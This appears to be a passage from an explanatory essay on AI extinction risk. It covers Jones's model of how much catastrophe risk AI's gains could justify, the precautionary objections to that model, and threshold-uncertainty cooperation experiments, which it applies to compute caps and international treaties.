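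How long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit, and society should accept the 1 per cent annual risk for 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction would have reached one in three. At a value of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

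Jones says the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up". He therefore also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking when the alternative is a world with 2 per cent growth and no AI.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
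| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, money can improve people's lives only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. This calculation assumes that AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

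Jones finds that giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious about AI only if AI does not lengthen lives. With unlimited wealth and a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent.

The second result comes from adding up years of life. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles and stays doubled for as long as humanity lasts. For this, someone who counts every year of life equally, however far in the future, would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. But a person who cares about how many people get to live, rather than for how long, would not have this reason to accept the risk, because longer lives add no births and extinction would prevent all future ones.

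AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10 per cent. This is above the acceptable risk if risk aversion is at least 2 and lifespans stay the same, but well below it if lifespans double. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction is below every acceptable risk in the table. The dispute over forecasts therefore matters most to people who do not expect AI to lengthen lives much.

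Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. He notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered, even if it would be worth taking today. His calculation also has a single decision-maker, so it describes what all states should agree on rather than what one of them would do in a race.

### Refusing to trade ruin against gain

Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

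The precautionary argument is that no gain can compensate for a risk of ruin. Extinction, unlike the loss of a tenth of the population, leaves nobody to rebuild or learn from the mistake. Such risks also add up, so a society that took a 1.9 per cent risk of extinction once a decade would have only about a 15 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years. Jones's model provides a partial answer, because people value their lives more as they get richer, and each successful gamble should therefore make them less willing to take the next.

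A rule against any risk of ruin might forbid even stopping AI, because people could then lack the technology to prevent an engineered pandemic. A more workable rule would set a maximum acceptable risk of ruin and weigh benefits only among the options that stay below it. Somebody would still have to choose that maximum, but the prospect of enormous wealth could not justify raising it.

The precautionary argument also supports a treaty more clearly than it supports one state stopping alone, because a state that stops is still exposed to the risk of extinction if its rival continues.

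### Games with a simulated catastrophe

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) used volunteers and real money to test whether a group would reach a shared target if every member would suffer for missing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their design. Each player in a group of six received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

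A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Cooperation therefore pays only when the risk is above 50 per cent, and groups that failed at 10 per cent were acting sensibly. Even at 90 per cent, though, only about half the groups reached the target, so a high and undisputed risk was not enough to make people cooperate reliably.

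Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the number of chips the group bought fell below a threshold, called the danger point, every member lost a large sum. Players first proposed a group target and announced what they would each give, but these pledges were not binding. When the danger point or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel chose it at the end.

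| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the danger point destroyed it. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last player can save €15 by buying 15 chips for €6. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, so a €1 chip is a bad purchase for the buyer even though it is worth €2 to the whole group. The two thresholds for states differ for the same reason, but this game has ten players instead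 of five.

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty about the danger point a group can tolerate. Buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest only if the range of possible danger points is less than about 16 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and 500 students.

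| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game bought enough chips to have at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was ten chips wider, every group was certain to suffer it.

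Better science might improve cooperation if it located the danger point closely enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in which some groups received a warning halfway through. Before the warning, these groups knew only that the danger point lay between $0 and $240. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and lowered the chance of disaster, but not reliably. By then, the groups may already have been in the habit of giving too little.

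If states behave like these players, fear of catastrophe will not keep them under a cap on computation, because nobody knows how much computation would make an AI system dangerous. A treaty could still set a precise limit, but slightly exceeding it would not automatically cause a disaster, so the treaty would have to penalize violations. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties and cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

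### What student players can tell us about states

The games show cause and effect more clearly than history does, because the researchers changed one feature at a time, whereas real negotiations differ in many ways at once. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that their results apply to other dangers with a threshold, because they did not tell the players that the game was about climate.

But each version had only ten groups, and the players were equals who could not threaten or reward one another, whereas states differ greatly in power, can use trade, aid or force, and deal with each other for decades. Repetition and communication can help players cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which rich and poor players became much more likely to avoid disaster when they could announce what they intended to give. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski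 (2015) came a little closer to diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three.

The games may also make cooperation look easier than it is. No player wanted to dominate the others, and everyone knew the odds and could see what the others had given. Government experts often disagree about the odds, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether groups do worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation, but they don't show how large a risk would persuade the United States or China to stop.

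### Putting the risk into words and numbers

Barrett and Dannenberg used a spinning wheel because people find probabilities hard to understand, and their players seem to have understood the wheel. Officials usually get words or figures instead. Psychologists have repeatedly found that readers attach very different numbers to the same phrase. In the example with five states, "a small chance" could mean 0.5 per cent, a risk at which a ban does harm, or 2 per cent, a risk at which a treaty is needed. Two governments could both accept the phrase and still disagree about whether to negotiate.

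A single figure avoids that confusion but can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A range reflects the uncertainty better, and the 2012 game suggests that giving a range for the size of the loss need not weaken cooperation. Players who knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 did at least as well as those who knew they would lose €15. Giving a range for the danger point may do more harm to cooperation, because uncertainty about that point stopped players from cooperating.

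Another problem with the expected-loss test is that it counts 5 billion deaths fifty times as heavily as 100 million, while people's concern generally rises much more slowly than the number of victims. Ingram's survey on nuclear winter did not vary the number of deaths, so it cannot show how much the number mattered. If voters and ministers react to both tolls in much the same way, a small probability of an enormous loss may justify a treaty under the test without creating much political pressure for one.
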